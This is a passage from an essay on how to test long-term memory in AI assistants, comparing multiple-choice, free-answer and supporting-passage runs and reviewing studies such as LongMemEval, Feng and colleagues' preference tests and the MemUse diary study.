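A right choice shows, at most, that the system had some reason to prefer the correct answer to the three wrong ones offered. A system that remembers the choir rehearsal and the late train, but not which of them affected the dinner, can still pick the rehearsal because it seems the more likely reason to change the day.

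The tester can find out how much detail the system kept by asking the same question with wrong options that are increasingly similar to the right one. The wrong options might be a full restaurant and bad weather in the first version, the sister's other commitments in the second, and other singing events, such as a concert or an audition, in the third. A system that passes the first two versions but does no better than guessing on the third probably remembers that singing was involved, but not what kind of event it was. Each version needs its own no-history run.

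Research on human learning offers a partial defence of multiple-choice tests. Psychologists have often argued that these tests depend mainly on recognition. Little and Bjork (2014), in *Optimizing multiple-choice tests as tools for learning*, tested whether plausible wrong options make people recall information as well as recognise the right answer.

Participants read two passages, one about the solar system and one about ferrets, and took a multiple-choice test on one of them. One question asked which outer planet was discovered by mathematical prediction. The answer was Neptune. The wrong options were either Uranus and Saturn, which are also outer planets, or Mercury and Mars, which are easy to rule out. A few minutes later, participants answered new questions without options, including some whose answers had been wrong options earlier, such as which planet revolves around the sun on its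 side (Uranus).

In the first experiment, 28 students correctly answered 47% of these new questions when the answer had been a competitive wrong option, compared with 36% of similar questions about the passage that had no multiple-choice test. In the second, with 96 people, the figures were 46% and 37%. Scores did not improve in either experiment when the answer had been an easily dismissed option.

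Little and Bjork conclude that people retrieve facts about each plausible option in order to choose between them. If the plausible options had only become more familiar, people would have given them more often as wrong answers to the new questions, and they didn't.

This may not apply to language models, for several reasons. The experiments measured a lasting change in people's memories after the test, but answering a question doesn't normally strengthen a model's stored memories. People can also search their memories for each option as they read it, while many models have only the text that a search has already returned. If that text doesn't mention the late train, the model has nothing to retrieve about it. And a model can choose a letter by judging which option fits best, without going through the facts about the others.

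Models that reason at length before answering may do something closer to what Little and Bjork describe. To test this, a tester could ask the model why it rejected each wrong option and check its reasons against the history. A reason such as "The late train made her miss the dentist" is specific and true, and a system with only a vague sense of familiarity couldn't easily produce it. The model might still have constructed the explanation after choosing. The method also works only for options with a basis in the history, which is another reason to draw some of the wrong options from it.

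### Looking the answer up

When the whole transcript is in the prompt, the system doesn't have to select what to store or retrieve the right passage, so the score measures how well the model reads.

The main objection to LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of LongMemEval, is that a model can read the whole chat history while answering. Each question comes with about 115,000 tokens of chat, which fit in the context windows of most current models. Penfield Labs calls the benchmark "a context window test, not a memory test", and Tanguturi argues that a model with a large enough window needs no memory software to pass. LongMemEval-S uses free-form questions, but a multiple-choice version would have the same problem.

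Accuracy varies widely even when models have the full history in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Memory* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 89.2% of the questions correctly. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026), four open models scored between 19.2% and 38.0%. So the test isn't trivial, but a low score from one of these models can't be due to lost information, provided the whole transcript fit.

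A model can even score higher with a memory system than with the full transcript, because it has less to read. Penfield cites results from Mastra, which builds a memory system, showing that GPT-4o scored 60.2% with the full history and 84.2% with Mastra's system. Penfield treats this as skill in managing the context window rather than memory, which seems too sharp a distinction because choosing what to keep from 115,000 tokens is a large part of a memory system's job. The result can't show whether the system would still work with a history too long for the window.

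The objection also applies more to how people run the benchmark than to its design. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the system receives the sessions one at a time and gets the question after the last one. The paper also compares reading with memory, using 97 questions and short histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered 91.8% of the questions correctly with the history in its prompt. When people typed the same sessions into ChatGPT running GPT-4o and asked the question in a new chat, it answered 57.7% correctly.

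Since the questions were the same, most of the 34-point gap probably came from ChatGPT's memory feature, which tended to overwrite important information. The test dates from August 2024 and is weak evidence about ChatGPT today, but the comparison is still worth copying in other tests. A tester should feed in the sessions one by one, ask the question in a new session that contains only what the memory system supplies, and report that score next to the score the model gets with the full transcript.

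A history too long for the model's context window also helps. LongMemEval-M has about 1.5 million tokens per question, too many for a one-million-token window. This will stop working once windows are large enough to hold the history, but the comparison with the full transcript will remain useful.

### Knowing a fact and using it

People usually want an assistant to take into account what they said in earlier conversations, and they rarely quiz it about those conversations. A recall test doesn't measure whether the assistant takes what they said into account.

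Feng and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. They placed 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users in chat histories and tested 16 systems on each preference twice, in independent sessions. In the first test, they asked about the preference directly, for example "Do I have seasonal pollen allergies?" In the second, they made a request to which the preference was relevant, such as asking for a spring picnic spot without mentioning the allergy. A judge model compared the reply with one from the same model without memory. The reply passed only if it took the preference into account in a way that the other didn't.

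The best systems acted on only about two thirds of the preferences they recalled. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it had the full history in its prompt and on 54.6% when it used Mem0.

The gap between recalling a preference and acting on it could be very large for health information. When users had stated their health preferences directly, GPT-4o recalled all of them, but its replies reflected only 18.5%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 98.8%, and its replies reflected 87.7%. Feng and colleagues conclude that models make least use of health information, which is true of the average across memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini. In their tables, however, Claude acted on a larger share of the health preferences it recalled (71.3%) than of the neutral ones (57.1%).

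The scoring probably understates how often the systems used the information in memory. If the reply without memory already suggests an indoor picnic, an equally good reply with memory fails because it is no different.

Feng and colleagues also examined 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the recall test but failed to act on the user's preference. Putting the original conversation in the prompt fixed 30.7% of them, so in those cases the search had missed it. Another 53.0% passed only when the prompt stated the preference outright, and the remaining 16.2% failed even then. When the user had originally stated the preference directly, nearly half of the failures happened because the search missed the conversation.

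A likely reason is that the recall question names the allergy and the picnic request doesn't. The wording of a direct question can therefore help a search, just as answer options can, and free-form questions remove only the help from the options.

*MemUse* studied the same gap with real users. For four months, 40 people wrote to an AI diary companion that used one of seven kinds of memory, chosen at random for each session. Accuracy on existing memory benchmarks ranged from 19.7% with only a summary of earlier conversations to 70.1% with the summary and every earlier message, but users' satisfaction hardly changed. Every version included the summary, so the result shows only that adding more memory to it made little difference to satisfaction. Users might still have been less satisfied with no memory at all.

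The researchers then looked at 72 moments when users referred to an earlier conversation. One user planned to relax with music that the companion had recommended. GPT-4.1-mini had every earlier message in its prompt, but it replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and named no music. When asked directly, it named Bruno Mars and four Japanese artists.

Over all 72 moments, the model answered 78.8% of the direct questions correctly, but its natural replies mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a good reply wouldn't list all five musicians. A fairer measure is the share of replies that showed any memory of the topic, which was 22.2%. In 23.6% of the replies, the model invented details about the earlier conversation.

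With Mem0, the same model did much better in conversation, showing memory of the topic in 58.3% of its replies, although it answered only 41.5% of the direct questions correctly. Someone choosing between the full transcript and Mem0 by recall score would have picked the worse one for conversation. Newer models were better at showing memory in their replies, but giving GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more of the history also improved their direct answers and not their conversation.

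Users rated sessions higher when the companion showed that it remembered, but its accuracy on direct questions was not clearly related to ratings. This finding comes from only 48 sessions with 16 users, and other differences between the sessions could explain it.

### Three runs for each question

A tester can separate many of these explanations by asking each question in three ways:

1. **Free answer.** The system gets the stem without options, and a strict judge grades the answer.
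2. **Options.** The system gets the stem and the four options in a fresh session. If it uses a search, the query contains only the stem.
3. **Supporting passage.** The model gets only the stem and Marta's remark about the choir, as in an oracle-evidence run.

The free answer comes first because the options would reveal the right answer. A fresh session may not be enough, since a memory system is meant to carry information between sessions. It could save "choir rehearsal" from the list of options and use it later. The tester should copy the system's memory before the first question and restore that copy before each run. If a commercial product doesn't allow this, the tester can finish all the free-form questions before showing any options.

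For the third run, the tester must know which passage contains the answer. *WhenLoss* (2026), which compares seven memory systems on LongMemEval, notes that the benchmark labels the exact turns that contain the evidence. A new test should include similar labels.

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results on Marta's question.

| Free answer | Options | Passage | Most likely explanation |
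|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The system recalled the choir rehearsal |
| Wrong | Right | Right | It had a partial memory, or it guessed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | It lost the remark or failed to find it |
| Right | Wrong | Right | A wrong option misled it, or the free answer was lucky |
| Right | Right | Wrong | It used another passage, or the reason was easy to guess |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | It guessed from the options |
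| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The free answer was lucky, or the judge was too lenient |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The question is unclear or the key is wrong |

A model may fail with the passage only because the passage is incomplete. A reader can't tell who "she" is from Marta's message, "she has choir rehearsal". The supporting passage may have to include an earlier message that mentions Marta's sister.

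If Marta often talks about her sister's singing, a system that gives three right answers may have inferred the rehearsal rather than remembered the remark. Repeating the test with the remark removed would reveal this. If the whole transcript was in the prompt, three right answers show that the model can find and read the remark, but not that a summary would include it.

The second pattern is the hardest to interpret, but the wording of the free answer helps. "There was a clash with her sister's schedule" suggests that the system kept only the gist and guessed between the choir and the hospital shift. "I don't know" could mean that it had lost everything or that it had a faint memory but did not answer from it. "Her sister had a hospital shift" suggests that it invented a likely reason, in which case the later right choice was probably a guess.

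Only totals across many questions can settle this. Suppose a system fails the free-form version of 200 questions that the model can answer from the supporting passage. The tester then runs those 200 questions in three multiple-choice formats. The results in this example are invented.

| Run | Right choices out of 200 |
|---|---|
| No history | 62 |
| With memory, searching with the stem alone | 90 |
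| With memory, searching with the stem and options | 120 |

Guessing alone gives 62 right choices. The system's memory adds 28, so it kept something useful about some of the facts it couldn't state. Including the options in the search adds another 30. A tester who ran only the last version would credit the system's memory with 58 right choices beyond guessing, but about half of those would depend on search terms that a user wouldn't supply. The no-history run has to use the same 200 questions, because questions a system fails in free text are probably harder to guess than the rest.

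Testing whether the system uses the fact requires a fourth run. Marta could ask for ideas for her sister's birthday present without mentioning music, and the tester could compare the reply with the same model's suggestions without the history. If the assistant passes the first three runs but suggests a scented candle both with and without the history, it can recall the choir but probably didn't use that fact here. A candle may still be a good present, so the tester needs several such requests, preferably including some where ignoring the choir would be a clear mistake, such as planning another dinner during a rehearsal.
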